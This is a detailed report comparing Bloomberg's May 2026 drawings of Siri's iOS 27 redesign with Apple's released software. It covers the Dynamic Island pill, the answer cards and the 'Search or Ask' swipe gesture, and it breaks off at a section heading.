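# Bloomberg's May 2026 renderings of Siri in iOS 27

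## What Bloomberg published on 28 May 2026, and on what evidence

On 28 May 2026 Bloomberg News published illustrations of a redesigned Siri, the assistant that answers or carries out spoken and typed requests on Apple devices. Apple had not yet shown the redesign in public. It was part of iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple announced it as Siri AI on 8 June, in the keynote of its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), and released it on 14 September. The illustrations were therefore a prediction, which anyone with a recent iPhone can now check, at least outside the European Union and China.

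### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

At WWDC in June 2024, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features and the models behind them. It included a new Siri that would draw on the user's messages and mail, take account of what was on the screen, and act inside apps. Apple advertised these features, then said in March 2025 that they would take longer. According to Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like* (2026), the technology news site The Information reported that the WWDC demonstration had been closer to an elaborate concept video.

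Mike Rockwell, who had by then taken over Siri, explained the delay to journalists after the 2026 keynote. He said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it, as Christoffel reported in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (2026). The rebuilt version relies on models that Apple developed with Google's Gemini technology. MacRumors concluded in its guide *Siri AI in iOS 27*, written while iOS 27 was still in testing, that Apple had delivered what it promised in 2024 and added to it.

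By then Apple had agreed, in May 2026, to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over its advertising of the delayed features. The settlement covers people who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, according to Levine (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Settlement*. Levine gave the payment as $25 per device, adjustable up to $95. The upper figure appeared in headlines such as Scribner's (2026), *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95*. The latest estimate is lower. In November the lawyers for the class told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61 per iPhone. According to Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, that estimate holds only if filings do not jump before the 21 December deadline, and no money will go out before 2027.

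Apple had already shown the public a version of Siri that it could not ship on time. That is a reason to check any picture of that version's successor, including Apple's own from June 2026, against the released software.

### The article and its pictures

The renderings appeared in Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026), by Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg and writes its Power On newsletter. Gurman announced the article the same day as a "first look with renders", in a post that BGR's *This Is What Apple's Upgraded iOS 27 Siri Might Actually Look Like* (2026) reproduced. The renderings are Bloomberg's own drawings of an unreleased interface, not Apple images or leaked screenshots.

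Most of the article sits behind a paywall. The public knows the rest from outlets that quoted the text or described the pictures, and the longest quotations are in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 leak reveals new Siri design, Camera app, more*. (Its author, Chance Miller, held back most of the images out of respect for Bloomberg's work.) Between them, these outlets describe drawings of:

- Siri in the Dynamic Island, the black pill-shaped area at the top of recent iPhone screens
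- "Search or Ask", a combined field for searches and questions
- a separate Siri app for chatbot-style conversations
- Siri inside the Camera app
- a grammar checker, and two photo-editing tools called Extend and Reframe

Gurman's text also described a customisable Camera app, a menu for sending questions to outside chatbots, and a new gesture for opening Notification Center, the iPhone's list of recent alerts.

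Bloomberg cited "information viewed by Bloomberg" and people who knew Apple's plans and asked for anonymity because the software was not yet public. It did not say what the information was, which could have been screenshots, a video, a phone running a test version or a written specification. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features Revealed in Biggest Leak Yet* (2026) called the images "essentially re-created screenshots", which may well be right but goes further than Bloomberg's wording.

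Gurman also warned that Apple often tests several designs of a feature internally, and that the version it showed in June "could differ". The warning is sensible, but it makes the renderings harder to fault, because any mismatch could come from a design that Apple tested and then dropped.

### Reported fact, visible detail and an illustrator's guess

A reader of the article had three layers of evidence to go on, and they do not deserve equal trust.

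The reported text is the firmest evidence. Gurman stated as fact, with Bloomberg's backing, that holding down the power button would start a new Siri animation in the Dynamic Island. Text can also express uncertainty, as when Gurman wrote that Apple had been *testing* ways to open iOS 27 to outside AI agents, which falls short of a firm plan. A menu in a drawing looks equally definite whether Apple has settled on it or is only trying it out.

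MacRumors described the images as showing a dark Siri app with an "Ask Siri" field at the bottom, a microphone icon for voice, a paperclip icon for attachments, and a page of past conversations that can appear as a list or as bubbles. An illustrator is unlikely to have invented details such as the paperclip, so they probably come from something Bloomberg saw, though an outsider can't confirm this. MacRumors also wrote that the app is dark *by default*, as earlier rumours had said, but a still image can't establish that, because the app would look the same on a phone set to dark mode.

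The illustrator may have had to supply some of the details needed for a complete picture of a phone screen, such as the time on the clock, the background, a sample question, plausible names, the exact curve of each corner and the exact shade of each panel. Bloomberg does not say in its public account which details came from its sources and which came from the illustrator, so a small match or mismatch in spacing or colour is only weak evidence for or against the reporting.

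Experts cannot examine a redrawn image for fonts, version numbers or signs of editing, as they can a leaked screenshot, so readers have to rely on the reporter who vouches for it. The image cannot establish which test version it depicts, how the interface moves, whether a feature works, or whether another team at Apple had a rival design. MacRumors, 9to5Mac and Engadget all retold Gurman's report, so their coverage did not independently confirm it.

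A rendering shows one particular layout, whereas the sentence "Siri will live in the Dynamic Island" is compatible with dozens. This makes the renderings easier to prove wrong than the prose around them, and therefore worth checking.

### Why draw the images at all?

In its public account, Bloomberg doesn't explain why it published drawings instead of the originals. BGR wrote that Bloomberg made them to give readers an idea of the interface, but that is BGR's interpretation, and screenshots would have served the same purpose.

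Bloomberg's renderings had a precedent in 2025, when Jon Prosser, who runs the YouTube channel Front Page Tech, showed re-created images of the redesign that Apple later released as iOS 26. A reader commenting on MacRumors' *WWDC 2025 Rumor Report Card* (2025) said Prosser had not shown what he actually saw, to protect his sources. In July 2025 Apple sued Prosser and a second man in federal court in California, alleging that they had taken trade secrets through an Apple employee's development iPhone. Prosser disputed Apple's account of his role.

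Public evidence does not establish why Bloomberg redrew its images. It may have wanted to protect a source or avoid a lawsuit, but Apple sued Prosser even though he had redrawn the material, and its complaint centred on how the information had left the company. Bloomberg described its own material as information it had "viewed", and if it kept no copy, it would have had to draw the images anyway.

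### What readers already knew in words

Much of what Bloomberg's renderings showed was not new. 9to5Mac said the report "largely rehashes" Bloomberg's earlier reporting on the new Siri, this time with illustrations, while MacRumors called it the biggest iOS 27 leak yet. Both descriptions are defensible, and comparing the report with the earlier ones reconciles them.

In his 19 April newsletter, Gurman took Apple's graphic advertising WWDC as a hint of the new Siri design. MacRumors' *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026) summarised the newsletter's main points. Bloomberg published a longer report on 12 May, which MacRumors summarised in *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App*. The table compares those two summaries with the descriptions of the 28 May article.

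| | 19 April | 12 May | 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Island | "Search or Ask" prompt, glowing cursor, thin glow at the edges | pill-shaped animation, transparent results card | the same, drawn |
| Search or Ask | the name of the prompt | opens with a swipe from the top centre, in any app | the same, drawn; Notification Center moves to the top-left corner |
| Siri app | comes preinstalled, keeps a conversation history | grid of past chats, search bar, "+" button, uploads, voice input | dark screen, "Ask Siri" field, microphone and paperclip icons, chats as list or bubbles |
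| Outside chatbots | not mentioned | a choice in the search bar, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | a drop-down menu; internal tests with Gemini and Claude |
| Camera and Photos | not mentioned | changes planned | Siri in the Camera app, Extend, Reframe |

The structure of the new Siri was public by 12 May. That day's report described where Siri would appear, how to open it, and a separate Siri app with file uploads. The pictures added the layout, showing which icon sits at which edge of the screen and what is next to it. This matters for scoring because, if the released iPhone has a search field that opens with a swipe from the top centre, the credit belongs to Gurman's reporting in April and May, and the 28 May drawing deserves little extra. The paperclip is a better test of the drawing because nobody had mentioned one before.

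### Gurman's record the year before

The accuracy of a redrawn image depends on the reporter behind it, so Gurman's record matters. MacRumors graded the main leakers after WWDC 2025 and gave Gurman an A+, with no misses listed. He had correctly reported that Apple would renumber its operating systems, making the next iPhone version iOS 26. He had also described the Liquid Glass design, Mac-like features for the iPad, live translation of calls and texts, and new Games and Preview apps for the iPhone. Prosser received a B. He was right about the translucent look and the floating tab bar but wrong about round app icons.

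MacRumors said the grades were "just for fun", and its readers pointed out flaws in them. One asked for the ratio of correct claims to false ones, since by this reader's count Gurman makes about 260 claims a year and some must come true by chance. Another noticed that MacRumors gave a lesser-known leaker an F for a feature that Apple never announced, but gave itself and 9to5Mac a C- for the same kind of miss. A third objected to Prosser's grade, arguing that he had said only that the icons *may* be circular.

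The comparison with a die is poor because a six comes up one time in six, whereas hardly anyone guessing at random would have come up with the name "iOS 26" when the previous version was iOS 18. Gurman's detailed hits are good evidence that he had well-informed sources. But the complaint about the missing ratio is still valid, because an accuracy rate can't be calculated from a report card that covered only "the bigger hits and misses", selected afterwards. An accuracy rate for the renderings can be calculated by checking everything that was drawn, including the parts that nobody remembers.

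### The dates, devices and countries

Two dates matter most for the comparison. On 8 June Apple (2026) announced Siri AI and opened it to developers for testing, with a beta for ordinary users to follow later in the year. Public testers also got access before the autumn, though some had to queue. A reader commenting below the MacRumors guide complained of having been on a "wait list" for the new Siri since the weekend. On 14 September Apple (2026) released iOS 27 to everyone, with Siri AI still labelled "beta" and working only in English. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that iOS 27.2 added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October.

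On iPhones, Siri AI needs a 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards. That excludes the iPhone 14 Pro, which has a Dynamic Island. Siri AI also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, the Vision Pro, and recent Apple Watches with a supported iPhone nearby. In May, one MacRumors reader asked where Siri would appear on the iPhone 16e, which can run Siri AI but has no Dynamic Island. Drawings of Siri in the Dynamic Island don't show where it would appear on that phone.

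iPhone owners in two large markets could not make the comparison when iOS 27 came out. Apple said in June that Siri AI would not be available on any device in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. Holt (2026) reported in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* that the matter was still unresolved when Apple released the software in September.

In the European Union the exclusion covers iPhones and iPads but not Macs, Apple Watches or the Vision Pro. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that obliges the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. It said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting other assistants. The European Commission replied the next day that the decision was Apple's alone. According to Chan's *Apple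 and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the law prevents Apple from introducing new products and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption. Apple described the 18 months as a gradual introduction of a technical solution. Neither side disputes that Apple may launch if it gives other assistants the access that Siri has, but they disagree about whether Apple can do so without exposing users' data and about how serious its proposal was. Apple proposed a "Trusted System Agent", software that would stand between outside assistants and the phone. A Commission official said it never got beyond a general concept, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026).

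Those talks, held on 30 June, did not lead to a launch. According to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), Gurman thought in early October that a delay of about five months was the best case. The October update again excluded European iPhones. According to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), the mood had improved by 2 November: Apple was speaking of constructive cooperation, and a German journalist had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than the company's official footnote implied. The article's date for a European launch, spring 2027 with iOS 27.5, is a guess.

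### Matched, differed, or cannot be checked

This report gives each thing that Bloomberg drew or described one of three verdicts. It *matched* if the released software has the same element in the same place with the same function. It *differed* if the software has something else there or lacks the element. It *cannot be checked* if no public description of the software is detailed enough to tell, or if the detail is the kind an illustrator makes up to fill a screen.

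This report compares the renderings with the software of 14 September. It also uses Apple's 8 June announcement where that shows an element clearly, though Apple's publicity for Siri has been wrong before. Later changes are counted separately. In November, for example, Apple began testing daily limits on Siri AI features that run on its servers, which drawings from May could not have been expected to show. "Differed" means only that a rendering did not match the software. Gurman's sources may have described a design accurately before Apple replaced it.

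Two statements from the article show how the test works. Gurman wrote that Apple could release the new Siri as early as September, and Apple did, so that statement counts as matched. He also wrote that Apple often tests several designs of the same feature, which cannot be checked because Apple does not publish the designs it drops.

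## Siri in the Dynamic Island and its transparent answer cards

For several years, Siri appeared on the iPhone as a round, glowing orb at the bottom of the screen. In 2024, on iPhones that could run Apple Intelligence, Apple replaced the orb with a band of coloured light around the edge of the display. Bloomberg's renderings instead show Siri as a pill-shaped animation in the Dynamic Island.

MacRumors' *Siri Interface May Move to Dynamic Island on Newer iPhones* (2023) had already reported a rumour that Apple would move Siri there in iOS 17, but Apple did not. One reader objected that the orb was easier to reach with one hand, and that users could tap it again to ask a follow-up question or repeat one that Siri had misheard. With Siri at the top of the screen, users need another way to continue the conversation after the first reply, and in the 2026 design they do so from the answer card.

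### Why Siri is a pill on the iPhone

In iOS 27, a swirling, glowing shape expands from the Dynamic Island when the user activates Siri, according to MacRumors' *Siri Uses Pill Shape to Hide the Dynamic Island in iOS 27* (2026). The animation hides the display cutouts for the front camera and face-recognition sensors, which the Island surrounds. On the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, Siri first appears as a circle.

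Both MacRumors and 9to5Mac's *Siri AI hints at new iPhone 18 Pro design change* attribute the difference to the width of the Dynamic Island, which the leaker Ice Universe gave as about 20.7 mm on the iPhone 17 Pro. A circle wide enough to cover it would be just as tall, and one 9to5Mac reader pointed out that such an orb would run off the top of the screen.

9to5Mac went further and predicted that Siri would become a sphere on the iPhone 18 Pro, which was expected to have a narrower Island. In *Siri AI will be more 'all-rounded' with the iPhone 18 series*, Notebookcheck wrote only that the shape "might change". The same 9to5Mac reader thought that Siri's shape was no evidence about future hardware. In September, Apple (2026) gave the iPhone 18 Pro a smaller Dynamic Island, with room for three live updates at once, but it announced no new shape for Siri, which leaves the sphere prediction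 unsettled.

All this makes the pill a weaker test of the renderings' accuracy. The Dynamic Island is itself a pill, so an illustrator who knew only that Siri was moving there would probably have drawn one.

### From the request to the conversation

According to MacRumors' summary of Bloomberg's 12 May report, the pill-shaped animation appears when the user says the wake word or holds down the side button. The reply then appears on a transparent answer card, which the user can swipe to open a conversation. MacRumors compared the conversation view to an iMessage chat.

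MacRumors' *iOS 27's Siri App and 'Search or Ask' Feature* summarizes the 28 May article slightly differently. In its account, a "rich text card" pops out of the Dynamic Island to show the results of a typed search or question, and swiping down further opens a conversation in the Siri app. The card was therefore reported to serve both spoken and typed requests.

The forecast's least risky predictions were about how users would activate Siri. iDrop News' *Siri's New Island Home* said users would keep the two existing methods, voice and the side button, and gain a third, swiping down from the top centre of the screen. Apple confirmed all three on 8 June.

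Apple's announcement gives little detail about what happens between the request and the reply, but people who tried the software have described it. According to MacRumors, an animation runs while Siri works, and the bubble then expands into a short response. Swiping down on it brings up a text bar for a follow-up question, with a "+" button for adding images or documents. Spoken and typed requests share this space. Gizmodo's reviewer, after a month with Siri AI, described the same design, in which answers "bubbled out" of the Dynamic Island and the user could continue by voice or type into an "Ask Siri" bar.

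Siri's first reply is usually brief, but users can swipe down for more detail. In *Siri AI Hands On*, the reviewer asked aloud for a beach hike near the Golden Gate Bridge with a view of the sunrise. Siri recommended a popular trail in the Presidio and another in the Marin Headlands. It read the answer aloud and showed it as text, with the key words in bold. The reviewer then swiped down on the text and got more details about each route.

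Short answers don't suit every question. On the first day of testing, one reader of MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* complained that a spoken request for a recipe produced only a description of recipes, with nothing to tap for the full text. Other readers fairly replied that the software was a few hours old and months from release. This is still a real weakness of the design, because a summary card is useless to someone who wants the full version unless it leads there.

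The accounts agree less about where the conversation opens. In MacRumors' guide, the swipe adds a text bar to the response, which suggests a panel over the open app. TechRadar's reviewer, who saw a demonstration, wrote that the little Siri window expands and "then you're suddenly in the new Siri app". These may be successive stages of the same gesture. Either way, the Siri app saves most conversations.

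### What the cards can hold

The reported cards covered people, places, news, weather and sport, as well as the user's notes, messages, emails and appointments. MacRumors also expected replies in the conversation view to include bullet points and large images.

Two of these cards have a clear counterpart in iOS 27. Siri shows the current forecast when asked about the weather and lists upcoming events in the format of the Calendar app, according to MacRumors. The others are harder to confirm, because a correct answer doesn't prove that Apple designed a special card for the subject. For example, Moren (2026) reports in *iOS 27 Review* that Siri gave the Red Sox's record over their last ten games, but that answer could have been ordinary text.

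Siri fills the personal cards with what it finds in an index of the user's messages, emails, photos, notes and files. Apple calls this *personal context*. Spotlight, Apple's built-in search, uses the same index, which Apple says works entirely on the device. Apple's examples were a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email.

Siri answered harder questions for reviewers. Moren's wife had texted him about a pool party, and he asked Siri when it was and who would be there. Siri got both right. It also worked out which person an ambiguous name referred to, because the name appeared next to that of the person's partner. Gizmodo's reviewer asked what foods his girlfriend liked. He had never told Siri who she was, but it found the answer in his notes and in messages from when they started dating, and added that she doesn't like salad.

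The quality of such a card depends on what the index contains. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, based on the July test version, warned that indexing a phone can take several days after the update. Its reviewer mainly used the Gmail app for email, but Siri found delivery messages only through Apple's Mail app. Apple had said that personal context would cover other companies' apps only if their developers connected them to Spotlight. A wrong or empty card may therefore mean that Siri cannot access the information, even though the user can see it on the phone.

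*Onscreen awareness* lets Siri use whatever is on the display, so the user can say "this" or "here" without explaining. In Apple's example, the user starts from a text message about a potluck, discusses with Siri what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Moren had a web page with flight details open and asked Siri to add the flight to his calendar.

That last step is an *app action*, in which Siri uses a tool inside an app. In Apple's design, software called the system orchestrator gets information from the Spotlight index and tools from an "App Toolbox". According to MacRumors, the toolbox selects tools that might help with a request. These can come from Apple's apps or from other apps whose developers have added support. Engadget's reviewer found that when asked about specific settings on the phone, Siri failed to help and didn't explain why or name the right menu.

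The 28 May report mentioned two actions in particular. MacRumors wrote that users could ask Siri when they were free before scheduling something, and could have it write emails, notes or text messages with information from the device or the internet. Apple announced the writing feature on 8 June, including drafting emails from scratch. It is less certain that Siri can find free times. MacRumors' guide has sample requests to add a meeting at 3pm on Tuesday and to move a 2pm meeting to Thursday, but none to find a free slot. An assistant that can read and change the calendar could plausibly do this, and anyone with a supported iPhone could check.

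### One request from start to finish

While driving, Moren asked by voice to hear an older episode about the American Revolution from the podcast *The Rest Is History*. He didn't subscribe to the podcast or know the episode's exact title. He made the request through CarPlay, Apple's system for using an iPhone with a car's screen and controls.

After a pause that Moren called "chugging", Siri told him it had found one episode on the subject. He had asked Siri to play the episode, but it didn't start until he said "Play that".

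The second command worked because Siri had kept the result of the first, so "that" was enough to identify the episode. Moren counted this among his "wow" moments with the software and wrote that he would never have tried it with the old Siri.

The reason Siri stopped before playing is less clear. Apple may have designed it to check when a request is vague, or Siri may have carried out only half of the command. Moren had to use two more words to answer the check, though only one episode matched and nothing was at stake. A check would be much more useful if Siri were about to message the wrong Eric, but this one podcast example doesn't show that Siri always displays a message before sending it.

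Voice alone also has drawbacks. On a walk, Moren asked through his AirPods how far away a skyscraper on the skyline was. Siri gave him a figure, and he then realised it had plotted directions to the building. An answer card with a map would have made that obvious.

### Devices without a Dynamic Island

The renderings that outlets reproduced showed an iPhone with a Dynamic Island. Siri AI runs on many devices that have none, and Apple adapted the design to each:

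- **iPad:** Siri appears first as a circle. MacRumors notes that users can call it by holding down the top button, and Apple also built it into Spotlight.
- **Mac:** Siri is again part of Spotlight. Pressing Command and the space bar opens a "Search or Ask" field, and users can control-click an image, file or piece of text to ask about it.
- **Vision Pro:** Siri is a three-dimensional object that users can place anywhere in the space around them. They look at it and start speaking.
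- **Apple Watch:** users can start a conversation from the wrist or continue a recent one from a suggestion in the Smart Stack, the watch's scrolling list of widgets.

Hall (2026), in *iOS 27 just broke 15 years of muscle memory*, wrote that the new swipe at the top of the screen affects the iPad as well as the iPhone.

Two supported iPhones, the 16e and the 17e, have no Dynamic Island either. iThinkDifferent's *Which iPhones support iOS 27 and Siri AI?* lists both, and 9to5Mac's *The iPhone 17e is a solid upgrade but looks dated* confirms that the 17e kept the 16e's notch. A notch is a black area joined to the top edge of the screen, so a floating pill would not hide it in the same way.

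Published descriptions tend to say little about iPhones without a Dynamic Island, such as the 16e and 17e. Stuff's reviewer wrote that Siri appears in the Dynamic Island "if you have one", and AARP, the American organisation for older people, said the swipe was for "models that have it". Apple's June announcement mentions the swipe only from the Dynamic Island. Owners of these phones can open Siri with their voice or the side button, but neither the renderings nor these accounts show what it looks like when they do.

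On supported phones with a Dynamic Island, testers saw the new look only after Apple gave them access. The reviewer in iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* joined Apple's waiting list and found out they had access when they swiped to open Spotlight and Siri appeared in the Dynamic Island instead.

### Reactions to the new look

Many readers who commented on the renderings on 28 May disliked them. Under MacRumors' report, the comment with the most votes was a joke that the new Siri was "made to be switched off". One reader called the design "so bad", wrote that it didn't look like anything Apple would make, and hoped the real version would be better. Another expected a repeat of the Copilot button, the key for Microsoft's AI assistant on Windows keyboards.

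Several of these comments were about AI in general or Apple's record, so a drawing was unlikely to change the commenters' minds. The complaint that the design was un-Apple-like was more specific, but it was based on a redrawn image, and the illustrator could have introduced the fault. The complaint was worth revisiting once people had seen the actual design.

Reviewers still disagreed, particularly about the colours. MacRumors' first hands-on report described a glassy bubble "with bright colors". Stuff's reviewer found the same early version muted, missed the colourful halo of iOS 26, and thought the Siri app's icon would suit an insurance company. He hoped that Apple would bring the colour back before release, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Moren, reviewing the finished software in September, described the search interface as a black bubble of Liquid Glass, Apple's translucent interface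 material, with "silver overtones".

In the comment with the most votes under MacRumors' June article about the pill, a reader preferred the old glow around the edge and found the floating bubble less friendly. Cult of Mac called the shape "out of place" on the iPhone 17 because the Island forces Siri to stretch wide and flat.

Others thought that Apple was misusing the Dynamic Island. This objection dates back at least to the 2023 rumour, when the reader who preferred the orb accused Apple of "shoehorning in features". A reader of MacRumors' hands-on report complained that swiping down from the Island leaves finger grease on the front camera. A reply that this was a complaint about touching a touchscreen got 25 votes. Engadget's reviewer called the arrangement "a tidy piece of UI design" but found it cramped in use, since the top edge already opened notifications on the left and the Control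 Center, the quick settings panel, on the right.

By September, reviewers who had used the software for a while were writing more about what Siri could do than how it looked. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) had been unimpressed at first and still considered the underlying models worse than the competition. But he called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" because it comes with the phone, knows the user's own data and can act in the apps people use every day. All three advantages depend on the system behind the card, which a rendering could not show.

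### What matched and what differed

No element in this part of the forecast clearly differed from the released software. Several cannot be checked, mostly because reviewers described Siri's answers more carefully than the look of the cards.

| Drawn or reported in May | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word or side button calls Siri | matched | Apple kept both |
| Pill-shaped animation in the Dynamic Island | matched | a circle on iPad, Mac and Vision Pro |
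| Reply on a card from the Dynamic Island | matched | the bubble expands into a short response |
| Transparent card | matched | dark Liquid Glass; the exact transparency cannot be checked |
| Swipe on the card to continue | matched | the swipe adds detail and a text bar |
| Conversation opens inside the Siri app | cannot be checked | accounts differ on where it opens |
| Weather and appointment cards | matched | forecast and Calendar-style list |
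| Separate cards for the other subjects | cannot be checked | correct answers do not reveal the card design |
| Drafting messages and emails | matched | Apple announced it on 8 June |
| Finding free times before scheduling | cannot be checked | published examples only add or move meetings |

The most informative match is the swipe from a short card to a longer conversation, because Apple could easily have used a button or opened the full conversation straight away. The pill, by contrast, followed from the shape of the hardware. But the swipe was already in Bloomberg's 12 May report, so little of the credit for it belongs to the drawing itself.

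## The "Search or Ask" swipe-down gesture

Swiping down from the top centre of the screen opens the "Search or Ask" field. Gurman's 28 May article described the field as mainly for typing, though voice "remains an option" (quoted by 9to5Mac).

To type to the previous version of Siri, which Apple now calls Siri Classic, users have to turn on the Type to Siri setting and then double-tap the bottom of the screen. Anyone with Siri AI can always type, according to Apple's support page. They can also open the field without swiping, by holding a finger on text, an image or a document and choosing Ask Siri.

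### What Bloomberg drew around the field

MacRumors reproduced the rendering and said that, besides the field, the panel would show frequently used apps, recent web searches, the weather forecast, and shortcuts for actions such as recording a voice memo. It described these as a revamped version of Siri Suggestions, which iPhones already had. According to Gurman's text, users could use the panel to launch apps, start text messages, add calendar appointments, search their notes, run shortcuts within apps, or search the web.

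Spotlight could already do much of this. An older edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes using it to open apps, find web pages, do sums and convert units. Since iOS 17 it has also offered actions among its results, according to Apple's *Use Spotlight Search on your iPhone, iPad or iPod touch*. For example, searching for the Notes app brings up an option to create a note, and searching for Airplane Mode brings up its switch.

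Gurman also reported that users could open the field over any app and that Siri would power it. In mid-May, 9to5Mac had quoted an earlier report in which Gurman described the interface as similar to Spotlight but able to show "more advanced results and additional data from within apps".

The drawing is limited evidence because it overlaps with the existing Spotlight. An illustrator who knew only that Spotlight was moving to the Dynamic Island could have copied the row of apps and the few suggested shortcuts from any iPhone on sale in May.

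### The top edge before and after

The iPhone has two downward swipes that people easily confuse. One starts at the very top edge and pulls a system panel over whatever is open. The other starts in the middle of the Home Screen, where the app icons are, and opens Spotlight. Siri AI takes over part of the first and joins Spotlight in the second. On an iPhone with a Dynamic Island, the result is this:

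| Where the downward swipe starts | Before iOS 27, or with Siri AI off | With Siri AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | Notification Center | Notification Center |
| Top centre | Notification Center | Search or Ask |
| Top-right corner | Control Center | Control Center |
| Middle of the Home Screen | Spotlight | Spotlight with Siri AI |

Since the iPhone X of 2017, users have been able to open Notification Center by swiping down from the middle or the left of the top edge, according to Smith (2026), in *If Your iPhone's Notification Swipe Stopped Working, Here's Why*. Siri AI removes the middle option, a change often described as Notification Center moving to the left. Smith points out that people who got used to the left corner may hardly notice.

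Many others probably never tried the corner. An older edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* told them to swipe down "from the top center".

### Why notifications had to give way

Apple could not extend Spotlight's Home Screen swipe to every app, because dragging down the middle of the screen inside an app usually scrolls the page. A gesture that works everywhere has to start at an edge of the screen.

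The iPhone's screen edges already had gestures assigned to them. With the iPhone X, Apple used swipes from the bottom edge for unlocking the phone and switching between apps, so it moved Control Center from the bottom of the screen to the top-right corner. Notification Center used the rest of the top edge. Because it opened from two places, Apple could reassign one and users could still open it from the other.

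Gurman gave the same reason on 5 June, in a passage that Stuff quoted. He wrote that users would open Notification Center from the left "because swiping down from the center now opens the Search or Ask AI panel". He added that alerts would slide in from the left instead of the top to match.

This explains why something had to move, but Apple has not said why Siri got the centre. Smith notes that users could already call Siri by voice or with the side button, and suggests that Apple wanted its assistant to be prominent because it was trying to catch up with rivals. A simpler possible reason is that Siri's replies come out of the Dynamic Island, so the swipe starts where the answer will appear. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gesture also changed on the iPad, which has no Dynamic Island.

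### Only with Siri AI turned on

Two days after the keynote, Hall (2026) reported in *iOS 27 just broke 15 years of muscle memory on iPhone* that, in the first test version, swiping down from the top centre opened Siri only after the user turned on Siri AI. Until then, Notification Center opened as before. The May coverage had not mentioned this condition.

Three days before the keynote, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026) suggested that the change might affect only the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models if Search or Ask required Apple Intelligence. Search or Ask does require it, but owning a supported phone is not enough to get the change.

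The swipe-down gesture still requires Siri AI. Hall (2026), in *iOS 27 breaks 15 years of muscle memory on iPhone and iPad*, confirmed this on 1 October, after the release, and Smith described the same behaviour on 5 December. Apple's *Turn on and activate Siri on iPhone* also lists the swipe among the extra methods for people who have Siri AI. Swiping down from the centre should therefore still open notifications on an iPhone 14 running iOS 27, and on an iPhone 17 in Paris, where Siri AI is unavailable.

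Apple seems to have adjusted the gesture during testing. Hall wrote in October that the behaviour had changed slightly between the first two test versions. Hall described Siri as taking over "most of" the top edge in June and "a lot of" it in October, which suggests that Siri's share shrank.

Jain tried the swipe on the notched iPhone 16e and 17e in the first test version, and it did not work, according to *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island*. He thought Apple might add it later. Apple's guide still describes the gesture as a way to use the Dynamic Island, so the two phones probably still lack it. Apple says that swiping down on the Home Screen also opens Siri AI on any device that supports it, so owners of these phones can reach the combined field that way, but not over an open app.

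Users who regret the change can return to Siri Classic by turning Siri off in Settings, turning it on again and choosing Use Siri Classic, according to Apple. Based on Hall's account of the gesture, swiping down from the top centre should then open Notification Center again, but the user also loses the new assistant. Apple's support page describes settings for the wake word and the side button but none for the swipe, so there appears to be no way to have both Siri AI and the old gesture.

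### One field for searching and asking

In the released software, the field reads "Search or ask", with a lowercase "a". It merges Spotlight and Siri. iDrop News noted in June that this brought the iPhone closer to how Spotlight has worked on the Mac for years.

A combined field has to determine whether the user wants to search or ask. Apple's support pages do not explain how it does this, but MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, published after a month of testing, found that the field could distinguish a search for an app to launch from a longer request.

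The user can also choose between searching and asking Siri. Spotlight updates its results as the user types, so anyone looking for an app can tap it as soon as it appears. To ask Siri a question, the user types it and then taps a blue arrow or "Show Results", according to iPhone Life's *Start Typing to Siri Right from Your Home Screen*.

Some entries could be either a search or a question. Engadget's reviewer typed "Black Clover", the name of an anime series, and the phone brought up the episode the reviewer had last been watching on the streaming app Crunchyroll. Someone else might have wanted to know what the series is about. Treating a bare title as a search is a sensible default, because anyone who wants an explanation can ask for one in a sentence. The result is also an example of the "additional data from within apps" that Gurman reported in May.

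The merger lets people make longer requests that the old Spotlight could not have handled. MacStories' reviewer was planning a drive from Gaeta to Rome, and Apple Maps suggested a route over narrow mountain roads. Without leaving Maps, where the old Spotlight was not available, the reviewer swiped down and typed a request, partly in Italian, for a route that kept to the motorway even if it meant going further south first. Siri suggested joining the A1 at Cassino or Capua, and the reviewer chose Cassino and was happy with the route.

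Jain used the field in a similar way during his first week. While a song was playing, he asked when it came out, without naming it. While watching the trailer for the new Spider-Man film, he asked who the actors were. He also added up figures in the field while looking at his balance in a banking app. Spotlight could already do sums, but before iOS 27 he would have had to leave the banking app to use it.

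The merger also has drawbacks. In June, one reader of MacRumors' guide complained that the new Siri didn't search online and had gone back to Safari's address bar for web searches. Settings that used to affect only search now affect Siri too. If a user turns off "Show App in Search" for an app, Siri AI can no longer draw on that app for personal context. Hiding an email app from search, for example, may prevent Siri from finding a hotel booking.

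### Is the swipe worth the broken habit?

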